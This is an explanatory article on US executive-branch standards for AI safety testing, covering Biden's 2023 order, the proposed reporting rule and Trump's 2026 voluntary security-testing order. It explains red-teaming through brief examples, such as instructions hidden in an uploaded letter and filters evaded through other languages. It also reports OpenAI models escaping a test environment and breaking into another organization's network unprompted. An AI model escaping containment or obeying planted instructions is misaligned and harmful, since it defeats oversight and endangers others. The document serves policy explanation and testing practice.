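# Executive-branch standards for AI safety testing and red-teaming

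## What executive orders can require and what AI testing involves

Executive-branch standards for AI testing are the rules, guidance and agreements that a government's administration, rather than its legislature, uses to set how people check AI systems for faults and dangerous abilities. In the United States, the main ones date from October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in June 2026 signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers can voluntarily submit their most capable models to the government for security testing. Congress has passed no general law on testing such models, so most federal policy on the subject depends on documents that a president can quickly issue or revoke.

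### How an executive order works

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the officials who run the executive branch, not to private companies. The president writes in the first person and usually opens by invoking the Constitution and the laws of the United States, as the American Bar Association's *What Is an Executive Order?* explains.

Neither the Constitution nor any statute gives presidents a general power to issue executive orders. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a primer for the US Congress, explains that lawyers accept the practice anyway, but that an order has legal effect only if it draws on a power the president already holds. That power often comes directly from the Constitution in foreign and military affairs, and usually from a statute in domestic matters. Richards's example is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president prioritize national-defense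 contracts and allocate materials. Trump relied on it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic, and Biden relied on it in 2023 for the part of his AI order that applied to companies.

A draft order normally goes first to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office. OMB sends it to the agencies for comment, commonly through three or more drafts, and Justice Department lawyers then check that it is legal. President John F. Kennedy set up this procedure in 1962. A president faces no penalty for skipping it, and Richards notes that some significant orders have been issued without it. An order that affects only federal agencies does not have to be published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

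Signing an executive order mostly sets deadlines for agencies. Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidelines that developers could use for red-teaming, which is testing by people who play the attacker. Trump's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the formal title of Order 14409, gave several departments 60 days to design the voluntary testing framework. The agencies then have to produce something such as a rule, a guide, a contract, or an agreement with a company. An order may not cover every agency. Biden's definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress made partly independent of the White House.

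An order about terminology shows the limits of executive orders. On 29 September 2026, Trump told the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The Department of Commerce is changing its communications to match, according to its *Super Intelligence* page. But the order doesn't bind anyone outside the government, and more than two months later some federal agencies still used the old term (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Federal documents from late 2026 often use "SI" where earlier ones use "AI", but for the purposes of testing the two terms mean the same thing.

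Any later president can revoke an executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of a policy that Bill Clinton changed in February 1993, George W. Bush changed back in February 2001 and Barack Obama reversed again in January 2009, each within weeks of taking office. Agency actions under a revoked order can last longer. A finished regulation stays in force until the agency completes the procedure for repealing it, and a signed contract runs until it expires or someone ends it. US policy on AI testing consists largely of guidance and voluntary agreements, which have no such protection.

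### From binding rules to voluntary agreements

A regulation is the strongest instrument an agency has. The agency issues it under a statute, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments. It binds private companies and individuals, who can be penalized for breaking it and can challenge it in court. Trump declined to authorize such regulations for the release of AI models. Section 3(c) of Order 14409 states that nothing in the order's testing section authorizes a compulsory license or clearance for new models.

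An agency that already has regulatory powers can also use them against one company at a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that controls sensitive exports, did so in mid-June 2026. It sent the AI developer Anthropic an export-control directive that forced the company to take two of its top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Such a directive binds only the company that receives it.

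OMB memoranda bind federal agencies and affect companies only through the agencies' purchases. If a memorandum requires an agency to buy only systems with certain test results, sellers will want to have those results. Binding operational directives have a narrower reach. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues them to protect the computer systems of civilian federal agencies, so they apply to an AI developer only if it runs systems for one of those agencies. In Order 14409, the White House gave CISA 30 days to release directives on the cyber defense of civilian agencies' systems, and dealt with military and national security systems in separate clauses.

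A government contract binds the companies that sign it, but a company that objects to the testing terms can turn the contract down. Guidance, such as NIST's technical documents, is not binding unless a regulation, memorandum or contract requires compliance with it.

Voluntary agreements and public pledges have the least legal force. Biden met AI executives at the White House on 21 July 2023 (pictured in Groll and Vasquez, 2023, *White House executive order on AI seeks to address security risks*), and leading companies promised that day to have their models tested before release. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that technology executives signed another accord on the day of the renaming order. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) relayed a description of that accord as a "morally binding"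 pact, which means it is not legally binding.

A company may find it hard to refuse a government request even when it has no legal duty to comply. According to 高, later in June 2026 OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners because the government asked it to, and officials approved some of those partners individually.

### The kinds of test

An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. People use the word for very different exercises. Suppose a benefits office wants to test a chatbot before using it on its website to tell people which payments they qualify for.

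The cheapest test is a capability benchmark. The office writes 200 questions with known answers from its rulebook, and a program scores the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot gets 160 right, its score is 80%. That score is exact for those 200 questions, but they are only a sample of the questions the public will ask, which are what the office cares about. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, a NIST publication distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the score on the fixed set, from "generalized accuracy", an estimate for the wider population of similar questions. If the office drew its questions at random from that population, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% range runs from roughly 74.5% to 85.5%. If 40 of the questions depend on the same rule, the uncertainty is probably larger, because the chatbot will tend to get them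 right or wrong together. NIST suggests statistical models that can give more precise estimates, provided the analyst specifies them correctly. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

Red-teaming is a search for failures that a list of questions would miss. The White House defined it in section 3(d) of the 2023 order as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under the definition, this work often takes place in a controlled setting and together with the developer, and dedicated "red teams" using adversarial methods most often do it. The flaws include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior and misuse. Because of the words "most often", the definition could also cover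 an organized search for flaws with no adversary, although an adversary is central to the term's ordinary meaning.

At the benefits office, a red-teamer might pose as a claimant and try to get the chatbot to reveal someone else's bank details, or upload a letter with instructions to the chatbot hidden in the text. A single success proves that a flaw exists, but if a week of attempts fails, other testers or more time might still uncover one. Red-teaming also doesn't measure how often the chatbot fails for ordinary users, because they aren't trying to break it.

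Safeguard testing uses red-team methods only on the protections a developer has put around a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering what it writes. If the office's chatbot has a filter that blocks Social Security numbers, the testers ask for the numbers in other languages or spelled out as words, and record how many attempts succeed and how much effort each one took.

The 2023 order distinguished what a model could do without protections from how well its safeguards work. Its main category was the "dual-use foundation model", a broadly capable model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Under section 3(k), a model belonged in that category even if its developer had fitted safeguards. This makes sense because safeguards can fail, and users may be able to remove them from an openly downloadable model. Tests of dangerous capabilities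 therefore work best with the safeguards off, though testers need them on when checking the safeguards themselves.

An uplift study measures how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than without it. The office might worry that its chatbot will help fraudsters, so it recruits 200 volunteers to try to write false claims that pass its checks. Half of them get the chatbot and half get only a search engine. If 30 of the 100 chatbot users succeed and 20 of the other 100 do, the measured uplift is 10 percentage points. But with groups of that size, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the office could not rule out that the chatbot made no difference. A firm answer takes more volunteers, which is expensive, especially when the task needs a laboratory. Official guidance on running these studies is still in draft, and NIST is taking comments on it until 22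 February 2027.

Monitoring after release can catch problems that earlier tests could not. Benefit rules may change in January while the chatbot keeps giving last year's answers, or the vendor may swap in a new version of the model, so that the old test results no longer describe the system in use. The office needs to keep logs, give claimants a way to complain, and rerun its tests regularly. Biden's order counted this monitoring as part of testing, and NIST has since published a review of current monitoring practices and open problems, based on workshops and the research literature.

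A chatbot could pass any one of these tests and fail the next, so the office has to decide which failures it cares about. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published in August 2026, offers a method for making that choice. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage process in which an organization builds an assessment around its own objectives instead of using a standard test. The federal disputes about frontier models, meaning the most capable models of the day, mostly concern a different sort of failure, such as a model that can break into a power company's network, which is much more serious than a wrong answer about housing benefit.

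### The agencies

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance that companies adopt by choice. Its testing center began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after the renaming order of September 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

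The National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of War's electronic intelligence service, handles the classified work. Under Order 14409, its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", those whose cyber abilities pass a secret threshold. CISA, in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and local utilities. OMB tells agencies how they may buy and use AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, which make it the only one of these bodies with a ready means of stopping a company from offering a model.

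### Main dates

Federal AI policy changed direction twice in three years. Mondaq reports that Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. He called for an "AI Action Plan" that same month, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, American AI infrastructure and international AI diplomacy. His administration then adopted voluntary pre-release testing in Order 14409.

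The last entry in the table is less clear than the others. White House officials said on 3 August 2026 that the voluntary framework was complete, but the next day companies went to Washington to review what *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) called the current draft. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* dated the framework's completion to August and reported on 10 September that the public still had not seen it. The White House chose not to publish the document, which The Next Web reported is not classified, although the benchmarks and the threshold are.

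| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Leading AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Order 14110 |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI |
| July 2025 | The White House releases the AI Action Plan |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
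| August 2026 | The administration completes the voluntary testing framework and does not publish it |

People hold four views on how the executive branch should use these powers. Some want it to require developers of the most capable models to tell the government what they are building and how it performed in tests, as Biden's order did. Others prefer voluntary security testing with the sensitive parts kept secret, the approach reflected in the 2026 order. A third group trusts neither arrangement and wants independent testers who publish their results. A fourth opposes any government review before a model's release.

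## The case for compulsory reporting and the 2023 Biden order

A company that trains a frontier model learns what the model can do before outsiders do. Supporters of compulsory reporting don't think the government should depend on the company's goodwill to find out. They want the law to require developers of the most capable models to tell officials what they are training, how they protect it from theft, and what they found when they tested it for dangerous abilities.

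Some supporters mainly want the government to have time to prepare. Palisade Research, which campaigned for stronger reporting rules in 2024, argued that AI was improving quickly and that federal officials needed information to get ready for threats to security and public safety. Others distrust commercial incentives. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) warned that companies may rush models out without enough safety testing, and argued that reports would let officials check for this. METR, a nonprofit that has tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) that reporting would give the government "critical visibility" into the largest models and computing clusters.

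The worry behind these arguments returned in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another organization's network without being told to. In an August letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), senators wrote that the federal government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge" and called the Trump administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable".

### What the order required

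Section 4.1 of Order 14110 dealt with how to test models, and section 4.2 with what companies had to report.

Under section 4.1(a), NIST had until 26 July 2024, 270 days after Biden signed the order, to write red-teaming guidelines. It had to produce two supplements to existing NIST frameworks by the same date, one on generative AI and one on secure software development for AI models. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful abilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The red-teaming guidelines were voluntary and did not cover AI inside national security systems.

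Section 4.1(b) gave the Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, the same 270 days to plan its own evaluation tools and testbeds (facilities for rigorous, repeatable tests). At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to cover "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do, so that the department would have tests ready for the next models too. The order provided no new money, and the department had to carry out its plan only as far as its existing budget allowed.

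Section 4.2(a) made reporting compulsory. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring ongoing reports from any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to develop one. Companies had to report their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs) and how they guarded them, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Finally, they had to hand over red-team results and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives.

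A separate clause required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power, even if they did not train models on it. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order used thresholds of computing power to determine which models and clusters had to be reported.

These deadlines left a gap. Companies' reports were due to begin in January 2024, about six months before NIST had to finish the guidelines on which the red-team tests were supposed to rest. In the meantime, the order told companies to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on four subjects:

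- **Biological weapons:** whether the model makes it easier for non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to develop, acquire or use them.
- **Software vulnerabilities and exploits:** whether the model can find security flaws and write the code that takes advantage of them.
- **Influence over real or virtual events:** whether the model can use software or tools to affect what happens in the world or online.
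- **Self-replication:** whether the model could copy or spread itself.

This list of four subjects is narrower than the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that evade human control through deception, all of which the definition gives as examples of serious risks.

The list also applied only to testing "that the company has conducted", so a developer that had never checked its model for self-replication had no result to report. Section 4.2(a) required disclosure but did not require companies to run any particular test or act on the results, and it set no score at which they had to delay or cancel a release.

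### The first reports

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the reporting requirement at a Stanford event in January 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). On 26 January, two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning models covered by the requirement. The White House said on 29 January that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel the reports. It also announced a draft rule that would require American cloud companies to tell the government when foreign customers trained the most powerful models on their machines.

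*Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), comments from the software and information industry trade association SIIA, mentions the survey's questions about general performance benchmarks and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. SIIA wanted later versions of the survey to put less weight on whether a company would "pause" development and more on whether it had the right protections in place. It also said that outside evaluators provide useful evidence but usually cannot judge whether a model is fit for release.

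The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) stated that companies had reported red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they possessed. The department did not name the companies or describe any result. Its statement is good evidence that the government could collect this information, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the reports were candid or whether officials changed anything after reading them.

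### The rule proposed in September 2024

The January survey was a single request, but the order called for reporting "on an ongoing basis". On 9 September 2024 the Bureau proposed a regulation that would require regular reports. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) describes the survey as a pilot.

The text in the Federal Register (2024) applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Its definition of a company could cover a university or research center. But the Bureau estimated that only zero to 15 companies exceeded the computing thresholds, all well-resourced technology firms, and noted that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use".

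Suppose a company planned in March to begin a large training run in September. It would have had to email the Bureau by 15 April, because each quarterly notice covered the following six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that later had nothing to report would have had to confirm this every quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

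Three of the four required topics came from the order: training activities, the ownership and protection of weights, and red-team results. The fourth covered any other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. The Bureau could also ask about matters outside these topics, so companies could not tell from the rule exactly what they would have to disclose.

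The Bureau justified the rule by the needs of the defense industry. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and surveillance equipment were already using AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know whether American companies were building enough of these models, whether they worked reliably, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It also had to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons. This reasoning matched the purpose of the Defense Production Act, although critics disputed whether the Act authorized the rule.

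METR supported the proposal but wanted changes to its wording. The Bureau had mentioned the four interim subjects in its explanation of the rule, but the regulation itself called only for results of "relevant AI red-team testing". METR wanted the regulation to name the subjects and refer to NIST's draft guidance. It also objected to the phrase "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests". On a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, improving performance in the ordinary sense would make the model more dangerous.

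METR also suggested measurements the Bureau could request. For biology and cybersecurity, these included uplift studies and the rate at which attackers got past the model's safeguards. For AI research, METR proposed asking how much a company's employees expected AI progress to speed up over the next year.

### Cost and confidentiality

The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. Trade associations complained mainly about the workload. The Bureau had estimated 5,000 hours of work a year in total, or about 333 hours each if all 15 companies had to report. That is roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (CCIA, 2024) argued that the Bureau's figure "vastly underestimates" the work involved. CCIA and SIIA asked for reports once or twice a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted them once a year.

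The Chamber said that to prepare one report, a company would have to coordinate its lawyers and the people who run its computers, build its models, carry out its red-teaming and forecast its customers' demand for computing. It also asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already described. CCIA proposed that a company with no new developments could simply confirm that its earlier report was still accurate.

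The Center for AI Policy replied that the cost of reporting was minimal compared with the cost of developing a large model or running a computing cluster. This seems right for the companies the rule targeted. None of the three associations offered its own estimate of the hours, and even if the Bureau's estimate was ten times too low, the work would have occupied fewer than two full-time employees per company. The industry had a stronger argument for clearer instructions than it did about cost.

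Open-source projects may have no single owner to file reports. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) pointed out that contributors often work informally and across borders, so it can be unclear who "owns" or "possesses" a model's weights. The think tank accepted that the government would benefit from better data on the industry, but it feared that a duty to track ownership and security would discourage contributors. It wanted adjusted requirements for open models and objected to using computing power to decide who had to report.

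Companies also worried about trade secrets. A thief who obtained a complete set of reports would have learned what the leading American developers were about to train, where their computers were and how they protected their weights. The Bureau pointed to section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. CCIA and the Chamber still wanted an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records, and SIIA asked the Bureau to say whether there would be one.

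A ban on publication doesn't protect the notices from hackers, and the Bureau had proposed to receive them by email. SIIA warned that if a company emailed an encrypted file and sent the password in a second email, anyone who got into the inbox would have both. Supporters of the rule shared this concern. METR recommended end-to-end encryption and strict access controls, and the Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. The Bureau could have fixed this without weakening the reporting requirement.

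The reports are harder to protect if more people need to read them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed that the Bureau share safety-critical information with other bodies, and perhaps become a clearing house for it. Sharing could get a warning about a biological risk to people who know how to respond, but it would also give attackers more places to look for the information.

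The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked the Bureau to withdraw the rule. The foundation, which campaigns against what it regards as the abuse of emergency powers, argued that AI was not an emergency and that the president was misusing a Korean War-era law. It warned that red tape would deter innovation and put proprietary information at risk, and preferred voluntary collaboration between government and companies.

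### Whether reports make models safer

A company could have filed every report on time and still released a dangerous model. The Center for AI Policy conceded that reporting requirements "are no guarantee that companies will act responsibly". It thought only required safety measures or clearer legal liability would change companies' incentives, and it treated the reporting rule as a step toward them. The penalties for not reporting were also small. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, willful failure to answer a compulsory survey carried at most a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

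Reports could still help officials who had other powers, or who wanted to persuade Congress to grant them, but only if the reports were accurate, and companies would have been describing tests of their own products. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) proposed several checks. Companies would describe their evaluators' expertise and conflicts of interest without naming the evaluators, because a test by people who know little about biology can give false reassurance about biological weapons. They would also hand over raw data, or at least the full range of results, because an average can hide a catastrophic result that occurred in one attempt out of a hundred, and companies sometimes discard such results as anomalies.

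Chaudhry also wanted a confidential channel for employees to contact the Bureau directly, in case a company's report was misleading or left out a disagreement among its researchers. IAPS made a similar proposal that extended to third parties. To check companies' claims about their hardware, Chaudhry suggested a national registry of large collections of advanced chips, which the Bureau could compare with reports from chipmakers and cloud providers.

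SIIA, by contrast, argued that the Bureau was already asking for too much, and that the volume of data would make the reports less useful to the officials reading them. Both sides have a point, since raw red-team data is valuable but an office needs enough specialists, with enough time, to make use of it. The Center for AI Policy accordingly said that the rule's success would depend on sufficient resources and good communication between departments.

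The quarterly schedule could delay news of a dangerous discovery by months, and the industry's proposals would have lengthened the delay. If a company finished answering the Bureau's spring questions on 15 May and discovered on 20 May that its model could copy itself to other computers, its next notice would not be due until 15 July, and it would then have 30 days to answer new questions. Officials might not learn of the discovery until mid-August, about 12 weeks after the company did. With annual reports, they might wait almost a year. Chaudhry wanted companies to report unforeseen capabilities within a week, and IAPS wanted the Bureau to be able to ask for reports between the regular dates. Short, urgent notices would probably have improved safety more than making the regular reports more or less frequent.

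### What ended in January 2025 and what survived

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) never became a final rule, most likely because time ran out. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished in a copy from mid-November. Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, only 101 days after the comment period closed. In that time the Bureau would have had to consider the comments, revise the text and get the final version approved.

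The revocation ended the president's instruction to Commerce to collect these reports, and with it the plan for regular reporting. A finished regulation would not have lapsed with the order. The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorize the requirements explicitly, which would have prevented a new executive order from undoing them, but Congress did not.

The Defense Production Act was unaffected, since a president cannot repeal a statute. NIST's guidance had always been voluntary, so it lost no binding force. The government's testing center, which Raimondo and Vice President Kamala Harris had announced in Britain in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, also survived. It worked through agreements with companies, and these did not depend on the reporting duty in section 4.2(a). By the order's first anniversary, it had signed agreements with two leading developers and tested a new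 model before release.

The Trump administration kept the center but shifted its purpose from safety evaluation toward standards and coordination with industry, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*. The two original partners, OpenAI and Anthropic, renegotiated their agreements to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to provide early access, so every major American frontier developer was taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In one respect this gave the government more than Biden's order had, because officials could test models themselves instead of reading developers' accounts of their own tests, but companies could now choose whether to take part.

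The public also lost a chance to examine the rules. Anyone could read the 2024 proposal and object to it before it took effect. But in August 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026) had to file a Freedom of Information Act request for the text of the administration's voluntary framework under Order 14409, the names of the participating companies, and the legal basis for the framework.

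## The case for voluntary security testing and the 2026 Trump order

The Trump administration has mostly asked AI developers for information rather than demanding it, as the Biden administration did. Its officials expect that companies will let the government examine unreleased models if it works quickly, keeps their secrets and claims no right to stop a release. They think government testing should focus on national security, and above all on whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The White House opened Order 14409 by crediting America's lead in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to burden it with regulation.

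### From Order 14179 to the testing agreements

Trump began by rolling back Biden's policy. On 23 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14179, reproduced in the notes to *15 U.S.C. § 9401*. He told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American "global AI dominance". He also gave White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan, but the order set no rules for testing models.

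The action plan of July 2025 kept government testing but narrowed its purpose. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, with help from agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The White House also wanted CAISI and the security agencies to keep their tests up to date, hire leading AI researchers, and check foreign AI systems for security flaws and hidden influence.

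Other recommendations dealt with the AI that agencies use themselves. NIST would publish guidance to help each agency test systems for its own purposes, and agencies would meet researchers at least twice a year to share what they had learned. NIST would also delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its main framework for managing AI risks, which shows how much the new administration's idea of risk differed from Biden's. The plan placed no duty on developers, and AGORA classes it as applying mainly to the government.

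CAISI carried out this work through its renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and, from 5 May 2026, through new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements under which developers let the center test models before and after public release and take part in joint research. Developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and that word suggests they can also decline. Staff from other agencies may join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which is useful when a test depends on secret knowledge about weapons. By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

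### Claude Mythos Preview and the change of course

The administration did not make cybersecurity a high priority at first, and Trump significantly cut CISA's funding and staff. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model did much to make it a higher priority. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026), Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber alarmed people inside and outside the government because they could find and exploit software vulnerabilities with unprecedented speed.

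A model like that gives an advantage to whoever uses it first. A bank's engineers can use it to find and repair flaws in the bank's software, but thieves can use it to break in through the same flaws before the repairs are complete. A public release gives both sides the model on the same day, and the defenders have the slower job because someone has to write each patch, test it and install it on every affected machine. Giving defenders the model a few weeks early gives them a head start, which is the main reason to combine testing with early access, as Order 14409 does.

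In early May, the White House was considering going further, with an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new AI models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cited the New York Times. Some officials preferred a system that would let the government see new models first but not block them. The White House's cyber office was meanwhile working on a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

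Trump chose the more limited option of first access without a veto. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to Eastern Mirror. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. But Warner's description fits only part of the order, since Trump did not bring back compulsory reports and made cyberattacks the focus of a policy that had once covered a much wider set of dangers.

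### How section 3 works

Section 3 of the order made the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) responsible for building the testing system by 1 August 2026. NIST had only a consulting role, although Commerce Secretary Lutnick had made its testing center the industry's main point of contact with the government.

The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmarking process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The order does not describe the tests, but one might check whether a model, given a copy of industrial control software, can find a flaw and write code to exploit it. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.

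The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company may therefore not know the threshold, so the framework has to give it a way to ask about a model that is still in development. Only cyber capabilities determine whether a model qualifies, so one that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would fall outside the order. The testing center could still examine such a model under its agreements with developers.

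If a model qualifies, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". This access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that might get access to covered models.

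The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its members would coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm the ones they found and distribute the patches. This work could matter more than the tests, because finding flaws in a hospital's software doesn't protect the hospital until someone fixes them. But the order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

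The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a company plans to give a model to those partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have access from 1 September under the signed order. Under the draft that Axios described on 20 May, the company would have shared the model at least 90 days before public release, so by 3 August.

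In this example the government loses about a month. The change from a minimum to a maximum probably matters more, because a company that hands over its model for one weekend still complies with the signed order. The May draft was voluntary too, so a company could have avoided the 90 days by not taking part.

Section 3 has no procedure for delaying a model that raises concerns in testing, and under clause 3(c) it cannot be read to authorize compulsory licensing. But that clause covers only section 3, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export controls against Anthropic less than three weeks after Trump signed the order.

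Three days after signing the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which concerns the government's own use of AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. It also directs several of these agencies to work with industry on protecting data centers and advanced AI, which could include joint testing. The NSA may therefore use the same covered frontier models that it assesses for danger.

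### The unpublished framework

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the framework before officials declared it complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that officials presented it at the White House on 4 August 2026 to a group that also included Meta and Nvidia, and that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. A month later, the companies were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

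The framework is unclassified, unlike the benchmark and the threshold, but an official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone. By early December 2026, no report of its release had appeared.

Outsiders know the framework's contents mostly from anonymous people who attended or heard about the briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of the last two terms. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. The order contains no such exclusion, so officials seem to have narrowed the policy while writing the framework.

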